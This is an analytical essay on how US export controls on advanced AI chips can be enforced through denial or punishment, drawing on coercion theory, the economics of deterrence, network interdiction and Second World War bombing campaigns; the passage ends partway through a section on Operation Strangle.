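# Enforcing Limits on AI Chips: Denying Supply or Punishing Violations

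## Chip restrictions and the two ways to enforce them

AI chips are processors built to do the vast number of multiplications needed to train and run AI systems. Their processing power is called compute. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to send the most powerful of these chips to China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules, which are part of a wider body of law called export controls.

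A licence rule alone does not stop shipments of chips, so a government can enforce it through denial, which keeps the chips from arriving or from working, or through punishment, which penalises people for getting them. Most policies combine the two, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which one made the restriction hold.

### Why governments control chips

An AI developer needs data, skilled staff, algorithms and compute. Algorithms and finished models are information, and anyone who holds a copy can send another across a border. Chips are objects. They have model numbers and invoices, and a customs officer can open the box and count them. The count matters because large systems need so many: Meta reported using up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. A suitcase of smuggled chips does not get anyone close to that. (The H100 has become the common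 yardstick, and analysts convert other chips into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same computing power.)

Few firms can make such chips. Nvidia dominates their design, with AMD, Google and China's Huawei among the others. Most designers own no factories and send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. For the most advanced chips, this has nearly always meant TSMC of Taiwan. TSMC relies on toolmakers, above all ASML of the Netherlands, the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and packaging plants join the memory and processor into a single part. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro then mount the chips, often eight to a server, and data centres install thousands of these servers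 and wire them together. Data centre owners can rent out this computing power over the internet, so the final customer may never handle a chip.

The supply chain has only a few companies at the top. Further down are distributors, resellers, freight companies and data-centre operators in dozens of countries, and any of them can pass a server to someone the rules forbid to have it, which the trade calls diversion. Renting is even harder to control by counting chips, because a customer abroad can use a chip's computing power without the chip leaving the country it is in.

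### The US rules, 2022 to 2026

The first broad controls, of 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800, with slower links, for Chinese customers. In October 2023, BIS's second round of controls dropped the link-speed test, which brought both chips under the controls. BIS said this round aimed to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make them.

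The 2023 round also tied the licence requirement to a buyer's headquarters. If a company is based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, the requirement also covers its subsidiaries abroad. The regulations call the embargoed countries Country Group D:5, which includes China, Iran, North Korea, Belarus and Cuba, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

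In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the far wider AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have sorted all countries into tiers with different licence terms, and it added a control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The rule never operated, because the Trump administration's BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, after protests from industry and allied governments. For the next year and a half, companies could not be sure which older provisions had survived. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS resolved part of this uncertainty on 31 May 2026 by issuing guidance that the 2023 requirement still covered subsidiaries outside China.

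By then BIS had loosened the rules on direct sales. Until January 2026 it reviewed applications to send H200-class chips to China under a presumption of denial, which means that officials refused them by default. (The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory.) BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review, subject to conditions. The Federal Register text caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to users in the United States. The seller's orders for China may not take foundry capacity away from American customers. The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers so that no forbidden party uses the chips remotely.

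The newest rule mainly covers remote use. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they apparently could lawfully rent them in someone else's data centre. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) connects this with the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand into the top ranks of AI-chip importers. BIS responded with an interim final rule, which binds immediately while the agency still takes comments. The agency's press release is dated 15 November 2026. The text went on public display on 16 November and took effect on publication three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the official term.

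BIS's Federal Register text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), sets up two separate licence requirements. One depends on how the chips will be used. A supplier needs a licence to ship covered chips to any country if it knows they will go to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country access to a "significant" volume of compute. National Law Review (2026) gives the threshold as more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance.

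Total processing performance, or TPP, is the measure BIS uses for a chip's power. It is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. "Aggregate" TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's figure of about 750 H100s or H200s, which count alike because they differ in memory, not processing speed. That many chips is under 5 per cent of the number Meta used for Llama 3.1. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low and points out that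 even the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

The limit is set in TPP, which measures a rate and not an amount of work, so a Chinese company can stay under it whether it rents 700 H100s for an afternoon or for a year. BIS adds up capacity across "linked" data centres, which share resources and workloads as a single whole, so an operator can't get under the limit by splitting one large cluster into several small ones on paper. But a customer that rents 700 chips from each of three unconnected operators seems to remain under the limit.

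Sellers bear most of the burden. An exporter must find out what checks a foreign data centre makes on its own customers, and if the operator cannot or will not say, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use. An operator that bought chips for permitted customers needs a licence if it later starts renting them to Chinese customers above the threshold. Operators already doing so on publication day have 90 days to get one. Systems used only to recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social networks, are exempt if the exporter reports them.

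Under the other licence requirement, shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence whatever their use, because BIS judges the risk of diversion there to be higher than normal. Officials decide case by case and weigh, among other things, how well the country's own export controls work and how far it cooperates with BIS on enforcement. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports with product, quantity and TPP, but they are not exempt from the limit on remote access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. The rule's own summary and the other law firms' accounts list only the five countries, so the position of the Emirates is unclear.

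The rule also tightens the checks that foundries and packaging plants make on chip designers, threatens governments that tolerate evasion, and formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

It is doubtful that BIS has the power to do all this. The agency used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the user, and WilmerHale note that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over such services. The bill passed the House, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), but it has not become law. BIS now also maintains that the 2023 rule already forbade shipments where a Chinese company was the real purchaser or remotely used more than half of a data centre's compute. It advises companies that broke the rule under this reading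 to report themselves. If this reaches a court, the limit on renting looks harder to defend than the five-country requirement, which is an ordinary control on goods crossing a border.

### What denial and punishment mean

The vocabulary for comparing these measures comes from the study of war, and several of its terms sound alike.

Coercion means changing what an actor chooses to do by changing the losses, benefits or odds it expects. For example, a distributor in Singapore might turn away a suspicious order because he fears losing his supply of Nvidia servers. Brute force gets the result whatever the other side decides, as when customs officers seize smuggled servers at the airport.

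Coercion can deter or compel. Deterrence persuades an actor not to start, as when the prospect of prison keeps a broker from placing a first order through a shell company. Compellence persuades an actor to stop or undo what it is already doing, as with the 90-day deadline for data centres that already rent to Chinese companies.

Denial makes the forbidden aim impossible or unlikely to succeed. A chip that shuts itself off outside an approved country would be a form of denial, if the lock worked. Punishment imposes or threatens pain for an act without making the act impossible. An example is a fine on an exporter whose chips reached China months ago and are still running there. Denial can stop violations by brute force or by persuading people not to try. Punishment prevents violations only by influencing someone's decision, so it requires a person or government that hears the threat, believes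 it and has something to lose.

"Denial" has three meanings in this field, and confusing them leads to bad arguments. Export lawyers use it to mean an official's refusal of a licence application. Customs services and engineers mean that the chips did not arrive, or arrived and would not run. Strategists mean that a government's leaders conclude their plan will fail and give it up. Any of these can happen without the others. BIS may refuse a licence, and the buyer may still get the same chips through a reseller in Malaysia. Or the controls may keep every chip out, and the target government may spend more on its own factories instead of giving up.

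In one common case, denial and punishment are hard to tell apart because the punishment is a loss of supply. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign parties to whom no one may send controlled goods without a licence. Putting a company on it denies that company chips. But if BIS lists a data-centre operator for what it rented out last year, partly to deter other operators, the listing is also a punishment. The November rule includes a similar threat, that operators who miss the deadline may "face future export restrictions". A measure counts as denial if it is meant to leave the operator too few chips to serve its Chinese customers, and as punishment if it is meant to make the operator regret having served them.

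The effect of a measure also depends on its target. The controls are meant to frustrate the plans of the state whose companies and agencies want the compute, which in practice is usually China. Washington can withhold chips from that state or hurt it in an unrelated way, such as through tariffs. The governments of transit countries like Malaysia and Singapore may have no quarrel with the United States and simply want data centres, so a threat to cut off their own supply has some influence on them. Companies, from Nvidia and the server makers to small resellers, can lose money, licences or access to the American market. Individual smugglers can lose their goods and, if a court can reach them, their liberty. A penalty that frightens a listed company may mean little to a broker who already planned to dissolve his firm, and a broker's imprisonment is weak evidence of whether his government has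 changed its mind.

A bombing record shows how a state at war behaved under attack, a trade estimate shows how many chips got through, a court file shows what happened to the smugglers whom prosecutors caught, and a laboratory test shows whether a device works. Each kind of evidence concerns a different actor and outcome, so a strong result of one kind cannot make up for a weak result of another, and each has to be judged first on what it can show about chips.

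## What theory predicts about states, smugglers and supply networks

Strategists have theories of how governments respond to force, economists have theories of how offenders respond to penalties, and mathematicians can calculate how much traffic a damaged network will still carry. Although they didn't develop their models with AI chips in mind, we can use those models to identify the conditions under which denial or punishment should work, and then ask whether those conditions hold for chips.

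### Why Pape expects denial to move governments

The distinction between denial and punishment goes back to a 1959 monograph by Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, who developed his theory in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). He also separated deterrence, which depends on what the enemy believes, from defence, which limits the harm if the enemy attacks anyway. Mueller's essay for military strategists, *The Essence of Coercive Air Power*, points out that a secret weapon can therefore only defend and a dummy weapon can only deter. Likewise, a tracker hidden in a server may help customs officers find the server, but it won't deter a smuggler who has never heard of such trackers. A chip lock that doesn't work may deter smugglers until one of them tests it.

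The economist Thomas Schelling described the "power to hurt" in *Arms and Influence* (1966). *Kosovo and the Great Air Power Debate* (Byman and Waxman, 2000) quotes his remark that this power is most successful "when held in reserve", because people give in to avoid damage that is still to come. So a threat works only if the target has something to lose and believes that giving in will spare it. A data-centre operator that expects to land on the Entity List whether or not it drops its Chinese customers has no reason to drop them.

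Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, turned these ideas into a theory that he could test. Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996) covers the strategic air campaigns of the twentieth century and asks when bombing made a government give way before its army had lost. He describes the government's decision with one equation:

R = B·p(B) − C·p(C)

R is the value of resisting. B is the benefit the target hopes to gain or keep by resisting, usually territory, and p(B) is the probability that resistance will secure it. C is the cost resistance may bring, such as dead civilians and ruined cities, and p(C) is the probability of suffering that cost. The target concedes when R falls below zero.

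Denial lowers p(B), for example by destroying the army meant to hold the territory. Punishment raises C. Pape also describes a "risk" strategy, in which the attacker escalates slowly to raise p(C), the target's expectation of worse to come. He thinks this strategy is weaker than ordinary punishment. He treats B as fixed because an attacker can't persuade a country to stop wanting its own land.

Suppose that B is 100, p(B) is 0.6, C is 50 and p(C) is 0.8. Resistance is then worth 60 − 40 = 20, and the target keeps fighting. If the attacker destroys enough of the target's army to lower p(B) to 0.3, the value falls to 30 − 40 = −10, and the target should concede. An attacker that relies on punishment leaves p(B) at 0.6, so it has to raise C from 50 to more than 75 to get the same result.

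If the stakes are ten times higher, so that B is 1,000, the expected benefit is 600 and C must exceed 750, fifteen times the original damage. Pape doubts that conventional bombs can do anywhere near that much damage to a modern state. He adds that nationalism makes people willing to suffer for territory, and that war makes them more willing, because they have already lost so much and have come to hate the enemy. He expects nuclear punishment to work where conventional punishment fails, because nuclear weapons can do practically unlimited damage.

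The equation on its own does not favour denial, though, because high stakes make denial harder too. With B at 1,000 and the other figures unchanged, p(B) has to fall below 0.04 before the target concedes. Pape prefers denial because he judges that armed forces can sometimes reduce an enemy's hopes to almost nothing, but can't raise its suffering without limit. He accepts that even a small hope of success can keep a government fighting. In *Hammer and Anvil* (2022), which looks back on the book, he admits that successful coercion usually costs nearly as much as fighting the war to its end.

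Denial also depends on the cost term. If resisting costs nothing, R can't fall below zero, however poor the chances. A country at war always loses soldiers and money, so once it loses hope it has a reason to stop. Trying to buy chips is much cheaper. Say a government values smuggled chips at 100 and the attempt costs it 1 in brokers' fees and wasted deposits. It should keep trying until its chance of success falls below 1 per cent. So I don't expect chip controls to make Beijing give up, even if they keep out most of the chips.

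Export controls on chips may not need to make China concede. Pape counts coercion as a failure if the target never chooses to concede, even when the attacker gets what it wanted by force. An embargo that kept out every chip while Chinese companies went on ordering them would fail by that test, even though it would achieve what BIS wants. Pape's evidence therefore bears much more on whether a government will change its policy than on whether a shipment will arrive.

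### Objections to Pape

Mueller points out that a single attack usually denies and punishes at once. Bombing an arms factory weakens the army but also kills workers, and bombing a power station makes civilians miserable but also stops the factory. Chip controls also do both. A Chinese company that loses its supply of Nvidia chips is less likely to build a leading model, and it loses revenue from the customers it can no longer serve.

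Venable and Lukasik (2021), in *'Bombing to Win' at 25*, report that critics found Pape's categories too mechanical. They add that Pape puts attacks on leaders in a separate category, although military leaders are part of the armed forces and killing them could just as well count as denial. Mendes (2019), in *Air Power Meets Clausewitz*, objects to the theory's foundation, arguing that what Pape calls successful coercion is just limited war and needs no theory of its own.

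Byman and Waxman worry more about how the equation leads people to think than about its labels. It suggests that one side adjusts the costs and benefits while the other only recalculates. But the target can also shift resources to whatever is under attack, silence opposition at home, or hit back at the coalition against it. Byman and Waxman think it pointless to ask whether bombing "alone" made a government yield, because pressures reinforce one another. They would ask how much using more force raised the chance that it would yield.

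Mueller's own version of the calculation deals with another gap. In his account the target compares complying with two possible results of resisting, success and failure, each with its own benefits and costs. Coercion should work when:

value of complying > P × (value of successful resistance) + (1 − P) × (value of failed resistance)

P is the probability that resistance succeeds, and each value is benefits minus costs. With chips, a government can gain more from failed resistance than from complying. Suppose that complying with the controls is worth 20 to a government, while investing in domestic chip factories is worth 30 after costs, even if they never catch up with TSMC. The government should then resist even when P is zero. Pape's equation has no separate term for the value of failed resistance, though that value may be the most important thing that a chip embargo gives its target.

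Pape had answered part of this in the book. He concedes that coercion by denial is hard to tell from ordinary fighting, since both confront the target with military failure. But he thinks a historian can still observe whether a government gave in while its army could still fight, and how long before defeat it did so. He counts any such surrender as a success for coercion, and a greater one the earlier it comes. To distinguish the effects of denial from those of punishment, he looks for cases in which one rose while the other fell. His later article cites the American bombing of North Vietnam, which harmed civilians less in 1972 than in 1965–68 but won more concessions from Hanoi.

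That is a fair answer to the claim that denial and punishment can never be told apart. It does not refute Byman and Waxman, who could accept every one of Pape's cases and still hold that denial works better with some punishment added. Nakao's *Denial vs. Punishment* (2017) partly supports this view with a formal model. In each round, each side chooses whether to attack the other's forces (denial), attack what it values (punishment), or surrender. Evenly matched sides attack each other's forces first. Once one side has almost nothing left to fight with, denial has largely decided the winner, and the other side switches to punishment to hurry the surrender.

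The other dispute is about stakes. Mueller thinks Pape's conclusion about punishment holds only because the stakes in Pape's cases were extremely high. Gurantz (2022), in *Does punishment work?*, calls this a selection effect, because if a threat of bombing settles a quarrel, no bombing campaign follows and the case never enters the record. Pape set low-stakes cases aside because he thought governments would rarely use air power in them. According to Gurantz, Mueller replied that the United States usually uses it when its own vital interests are not at stake.

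Whether punishment would work for chips depends on the government. Chinese leaders may regard computing power as essential to national security, in which case Pape's argument applies and punishment should fail. But chips are not territory and there is no war, so several of his reasons for expecting governments to resist are weaker here than in his own cases. Malaysia and Thailand have less at stake in whether Chinese companies can rent their data centres. Pape expects punishment to work only where core values are not at issue, which seems true of transit countries.

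The size of the demand also affects whether a threat works. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* models a threat as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose that a target holds something worth 100, sees a 40 per cent chance of keeping all of it in a fight, and expects the fight to cost 10. Fighting is worth 30 to the target, so it will give up as much as 70 to avoid a fight. Sechser concludes that coercers often ask for less when they know that the target is determined, and so succeed more often. A record of successful threats may therefore mostly reflect modest demands. Under the same threat, a transit government might agree to inspect large data centres but refuse to close them.

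### Smugglers and the expected penalty

Most law enforcement is coercion too, as Mueller remarks, since the police can't physically stop every driver from speeding. The standard economic model of it comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker treated an offender as someone who compares a gamble with a safe alternative. If the crime brings an income Y, the penalty is equivalent to losing f, and the probability of conviction is p, the offender's expected utility is:

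EU = p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

The function U converts money into satisfaction, and it can represent people who dislike risk as well as people who enjoy it. For someone indifferent to risk, the formula reduces to Y − p·f, so doubling the penalty deters as much as doubling the chance of conviction. Fines cost a government very little and detectives cost a lot, so the model seems to imply that governments should impose harsh penalties on few people.

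Research on real offenders, however, supports the certainty of punishment as a deterrent much more consistently than its severity, as the criminologist Daniel Nagin found in his review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). By certainty he meant mainly the chance of being caught. Lengthening sentences that were already long seemed to deter very little. Most of the studies concern offenders such as burglars and drunk drivers, and people who export servers through companies in several countries may plan more carefully. Nobody has shown that Nagin's finding holds for chip brokers, but it is a good reason to distrust policies that rely on severe penalties alone.

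An invented case shows how the numbers work. A smuggler buys servers for 8 million dollars and resells them for 12 million, a profit of 4 million. If the authorities catch the shipment, they confiscate it and fine the smuggler twice its cost. The smuggler then loses the 8 million and pays another 16 million, 24 million in all. With a probability p of capture, the expected profit in millions is:

(1 − p) × 4 − p × 24 = 4 − 28p

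This is zero when p is one in seven, or about 14 per cent. If the risk is any higher, a smuggler who cares only about the average result should stop.

Even in this simple case, raising the chance of capture deters smuggling more than raising the fine, because a captured smuggler loses the goods and the sale as well as paying the fine. At a one-in-ten chance of capture, the smuggler expects to make 1.2 million. Doubling the fine turns that into an expected loss of 0.4 million, while doubling the chance of capture turns it into an expected loss of 1.6 million.

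At the break-even point, customs would catch only one shipment in seven. How much smuggling this prevents depends on how smugglers react. The risk can stop the whole trade if they know about it, believe it and can pay the fine. If they don't respond to it, customs only confiscates a seventh of the chips.

The model leaves out a good deal, and some of the omissions change the answer:

- A shell company with no assets will never pay the fine. Its loss is only the 8 million dollars' worth of goods, and the break-even risk rises from one in seven to one in three. If the buyer paid in advance and won't get the money back, the company loses nothing.
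- Investigators may find the sale a year later, when the chips are already running in China. The smuggler keeps the 12 million and pays the 16 million fine, which puts the break-even risk at one in four. Even a successful prosecution then denies the buyer nothing.
- Prison has no obvious price. A broker with a family and a house in California may refuse a risk that someone beyond the reach of American courts would accept without thinking.
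- Smugglers act on the risk they perceive. They may know nobody who has gone to prison, or they may have read about an arrest that morning and overestimate the danger.
- Enforcement changes the resale price. If it makes chips so scarce that the shipment sells for 16 million, the profit doubles and the break-even risk rises from one in seven to one in four.

The last of these is the hardest for enforcement, because the price depends on how badly the final buyer wants the chips.

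### Routes and bottlenecks

If the threat of punishment closes some smuggling routes and leaves others open, the effect on the buyer depends on the network as a whole. The mathematics for analyzing such networks came out of the Cold War. In 1955 Theodore Harris, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, and F. S. Ross, a retired American general, wrote a secret report on the railways that linked the western Soviet Union with its allies in Eastern Europe. They modeled the system as 44 points joined by 105 links and estimated how much each link could carry. They calculated that the whole system could deliver about 163,000 tons a day, and they marked the bottleneck, the set of links that an air force would have to break to cut the region off.

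Harris had described the problem to two colleagues at RAND, Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson, who proved the general result now called the maximum-flow minimum-cut theorem. It applies to a network with a source, a destination, and links of limited capacity between them. A cut is any set of links whose removal separates the source from the destination. All traffic has to cross every cut, so the flow can't exceed the capacity of the smallest cut. Ford and Fulkerson proved that the maximum flow always equals that capacity. You start with any flow and look for a path with spare capacity, which may involve rerouting existing traffic. You push as much as you can along that path and repeat. When no such path remains, full links form a cut whose capacity equals the flow.

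The theorem explains why enforcement can remove most of a smuggling network's capacity without reducing what a buyer receives. Suppose that three separate routes lead to a buyer who needs 15 units a month, and that they can carry 50, 30 and 20 units a month. The smallest cut consists of all three routes, with a capacity of 100. If the authorities close the two largest routes, they remove 80 per cent of that capacity, but the buyer still gets 15 units a month unless the remaining route's capacity also falls below 15.

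Statistics on closed routes and seized goods would look excellent throughout, because they count only what the authorities have taken away. The buyer's access to chips depends on the routes that remain, and seizure records don't include the capacity of routes that nobody has needed yet.

Choosing which links to attack with limited resources is harder than finding the bottleneck. Kevin Wood's *Deterministic Network Interdiction* (1993), prompted by the traffic in drugs and the chemicals used to make them, showed that the problem belongs to a class that no known method solves quickly on every large network. Chips present two worse difficulties. Authorities can't look up the supply network the way Harris and Ross could look up fixed railway lines, and the network changes while they study it, because a broker can register a new company in a week.

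The other difficulty is that the narrowest part of the chip network carries mostly lawful trade. Nearly every advanced chip comes from TSMC, so a government could end smuggling by closing TSMC's factories, but that would also shut down most of the AI industry. Harris and Ross did not need to spare any Soviet freight. Chip enforcers need a cut that blocks few legal sales, which usually means working further down the chain, where there are many more links.

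### Substitution

The economist Mancur Olson thought it was a mistake to look for one good that an enemy can't do without. *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), his history of British food supply in three great wars, describes how Britain lost much of the imported food it was supposed to depend on and did not starve. Farmers ploughed up pasture to grow grain, and millers got more flour out of each sack of wheat.

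Bread is essential, but Olson points out that a country that loses a tenth of its grain gives up the least important uses, such as feeding some of its cattle, and moves land and labour to replace part of the rest. Because any good has many uses and many partial replacements, the damage from losing it is the cost of the cheapest adjustment, which is normally far below the total value of its uses. Olson criticised on the same grounds the Allies' search for key German industries to bomb.

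AI developers can make many such adjustments. They can use older chips in larger numbers, buy from Huawei, rent computing power abroad, train for longer, or write more efficient software. If a replacement chip does a third of the work of the original, a company needs three of them, plus the extra electricity and wiring. That is expensive, but the company can still develop AI.

Substitution takes time, however, and some goods take much longer to replace than others. Britain could plough up a field in one season, but ASML's lithography machines embody decades of work by hundreds of suppliers. China's largest foundry, SMIC, has made fairly advanced chips with older machines, though at a higher cost. Mueller, who cites Olson, agrees that air strategists have often chased false "panacea" targets. But he thinks some targets matter out of all proportion to the effort of attacking them, and that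 identifying them requires close study of the particular economy. The toolmakers look like a better target than the chips.

### Why partial denial can still hurt an AI developer

The example of the three routes assumes that the buyer needs 15 units and has no use for more. The same can be true of an army, since a division can fight and hold its position if it gets a certain tonnage of food and ammunition a day. Pape notes that the need varies with the style of fighting, so mechanised armies are vulnerable to attacks on their supplies, while guerrillas hardly are.

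AI developers rarely have enough chips. With more, a company can train a larger model, run more experiments at once or serve more customers. Closing the two larger routes made no difference to the army, but it would leave a developer that would have used all 100 units with only 20.

How much a shortage of chips hurts depends on what they are for. Serving customers takes computing power roughly in proportion to their number, so a company with a fifth of the chips can serve about a fifth of the customers. Training is less sensitive to a shortage. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error is proportional to computing power raised to the power of about −0.05. By that formula, cutting computing power by four fifths raises the error by only about 8 per cent, although a small difference in error can go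 with a large difference in what a model can do. A developer with fewer chips can also train for longer, since 20 chips running for fifteen months do roughly the work of 100 running for three. AI moves fast enough that the twelve-month delay is a real loss, though not a permanent one.

Network theory is therefore less discouraging about chips than about army supplies. Closing any route does some good, because enforcement does not have to push supply below a critical level before it has an effect. But without such a level, any route left open also does some harm, and the authorities can never say that the target has too few chips to matter.

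A further difference works against denial. An army burns its fuel and fires its shells, so cutting today's deliveries soon leaves it short. Chips last for years. What counts for an AI developer is the stock of working chips, and each year's leakage adds to it:

stock this year = stock last year + new arrivals − chips retired

If 10,000 smuggled chips reach a country every year and each works for five years, the country has 50,000 working chips after five years. If the authorities halve the smuggling from the start of the fifth year, the stock at the end of that year is 45,000, which reduces the available compute by 10 per cent. The stock does not fall by the full 50 per cent, to 25,000, until the end of the ninth year.

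Early enforcement is therefore worth more than late enforcement, and chips sold lawfully before a ban continue to weaken it. Obsolescence helps the enforcer a little, because when new chips are several times faster than old ones, the old stock matters less even while it still works, and a country cut off from the new ones falls behind its competitors. Anyone who estimates leakage has to state whether a figure is a yearly flow or an accumulated stock, because the two can differ by a factor of five.

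### Punishing the middleman to deny the buyer

Threatening smugglers with punishment can deny supply to a buyer. A smuggling route depends on a person or company that has decided to carry the goods. If the threat of a penalty changes that decision, as it can for Becker's smugglers, the route closes and the buyer loses supply, even though no one has threatened or punished the buyer.

Suppose each route belongs to a different middleman, each unit is one of the shipments that cost 8 million dollars and resell for 12 million, and the authorities catch one shipment in five. If caught, a shell company loses only the goods. An established reseller also pays the 16 million dollar fine. A large distributor loses the goods, pays the fine and also loses a lawful business worth another 100 million dollars, because its suppliers and BIS cut it off.

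| Middleman | Shipments it can carry | Loss from one capture (million dollars) | Resale price needed to break even (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large distributor | 50 | 124 | 39 |
| Established reseller | 30 | 24 | 14 |
| Shell company | 20 | 8 | 10 |

At a resale price of 12 million, the distributor and the reseller drop out, and only the shell company continues. It sends 20 shipments, of which the authorities seize 4 and 16 arrive. A buyer with a fixed need of 15 would still have enough. An AI developer that could have used all 100 loses 84, mostly because two companies dropped out without customs having to search them.

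But the buyer can raise the price. At a little over 14 million, the reseller comes back, and 40 shipments arrive instead of 16. A fine on the reseller is thus partly a tax that the buyer can choose to pay. Pape's argument about stakes therefore still applies, because a state that badly wants compute can pay a businessman in Singapore enough to make up for a fine, even if it can't easily make him share its determination. Bringing back the large distributor is far more expensive, at 39 million for goods that cost 8 million. The theory therefore favours penalties that take away something the buyer can't easily replace, such as access to the American market or a broker's liberty.

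As penalties rise, the trade should move to people with little to lose. The amount they can smuggle then becomes important, and it depends on who will sell to them. A shell company usually has to get its servers from a distributor or manufacturer with a great deal at risk. If that supplier fears punishment enough to investigate its customers, the shell company can't get servers either. The November 2026 rule relies on this by presuming that an exporter knew of a forbidden use when a data centre refuses to describe its checks. This works only to the extent that an honest supplier can tell a shell company from a real customer, and the people who set up shell companies put most of their effort into making that difficult.

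## Wartime campaigns to cut supply

Like a customs service, an air force that bombs a railway is trying to keep goods from a particular user and can rarely see how much gets through. After the war, though, the winner can sometimes learn from the loser's records what effect the attacks had.

In *Aerial Interdiction*, an official US Air Force study of eleven campaigns, Mark (1994) judges each campaign by how much weaker it left the enemy's army in the ground fighting than it would otherwise have been, not by how many bridges and trucks it destroyed. Attackers have weakened armies by destroying goods and vehicles, blocking routes, and forcing the enemy onto slower or longer ones. Chip enforcers can similarly disrupt supply by seizing servers, closing down a reseller, or making smugglers send each shipment through three countries instead of one.

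### Ball bearings and oil

In 1943 British and American planners chose the German ball-bearing industry as a "bottleneck" target, according to the military writer John T. Correll. Almost every machine with a turning shaft needs bearings, and about half of Germany's came from plants around one town, Schweinfurt. The planners hoped to hold up all German war production by destroying this one industry. Arthur Harris, who commanded Britain's bombers, firmly opposed the idea, and the Americans made the first raids, in daylight.

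About 200 bombers attacked Schweinfurt on 17 August 1943, and 36 did not return. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), which drew on German factory records and interviews with surviving leaders, found that Schweinfurt's output in September was 35 per cent of its level before the raid. A second attack on 14 October again did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of their 228 bombers and did not return for four months.

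During the pause, German officials gave one man unlimited priority in requisitioning labour and materials, dispersed the industry, drew on large stocks, and redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing. They also found that the bombs had damaged the machine tools much less than the buildings around them. By the autumn of 1944 output was back to its old level, despite further raids. The Survey found no evidence that the attacks had any measurable effect on essential war production. John Kenneth Galbraith, who had directed its work on overall effects, later wrote in Outlook India that such attacks were "sadly useless".

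But Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, claimed in his memoirs that arms production would have come to a standstill within about four months if the Allies had kept up the attack. Speer and the Survey may both be right, because the Survey judged only the attack the Allies carried out.

The campaign against German oil, which began in May 1944, was closer to what Speer had feared. Most of Germany's fuel, including all its aviation petrol, came from 13 synthetic plants and a few smaller ones that opened that year. These plants made an average of 316,000 tons a month before the attacks, but only 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. Their output of aviation petrol fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September.

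Germany responded as it had at Schweinfurt, by giving another official overriding priority and as many as 350,000 workers. But synthetic oil plants were too large and complex to break up and move easily, and this time the bombers kept coming back. At Leuna, the largest plant, workers restarted production about ten days after the first raid and reached 75 per cent of capacity by early July. After each of the next two shutdowns, they restarted production in only two or three days. The Allies attacked Leuna 22 times, and from the first raid to the end of the war it averaged 9 per cent of capacity. The attacks took more than 18,000 tons of bombs, compared with 12,000 tons for the ball-bearing plants.

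From May 1944 Germany used more oil than it produced, and within about six months it had practically exhausted its stocks. The air force cut pilot training. In early 1945 the army massed 1,200 tanks on the Vistula to stop the Russians, but the tanks had no petrol and the Russians overran them. The Survey had almost complete records for the oil industry, so this is the best documented of the successes. Soviet troops also contributed to the shortage by taking Romania's oilfields in August 1944.

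The planners also left German power stations alone, though these may have been a better target. They did so partly because they believed that the grid could make up a loss in one region with power from another. The Survey concluded that it could not, and that destroying 45 large stations would have removed almost 40 per cent of the country's capacity. The planners had overestimated substitutes, which is the opposite of the mistake Olson warned attackers about.

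### Railways and trucks in Italy and Korea

In March 1944, with the front in Italy at a standstill, the Allied air forces began Operation Strangle. Their directive, quoted in the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, was to cut the enemy's supplies until it was "impracticable for him to maintain and operate his forces in Central Italy". Over about seven weeks, aircrews flew more than 50,000 sorties and dropped over 26,000 tons of bombs, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *Operation STRANGLE* (2024).

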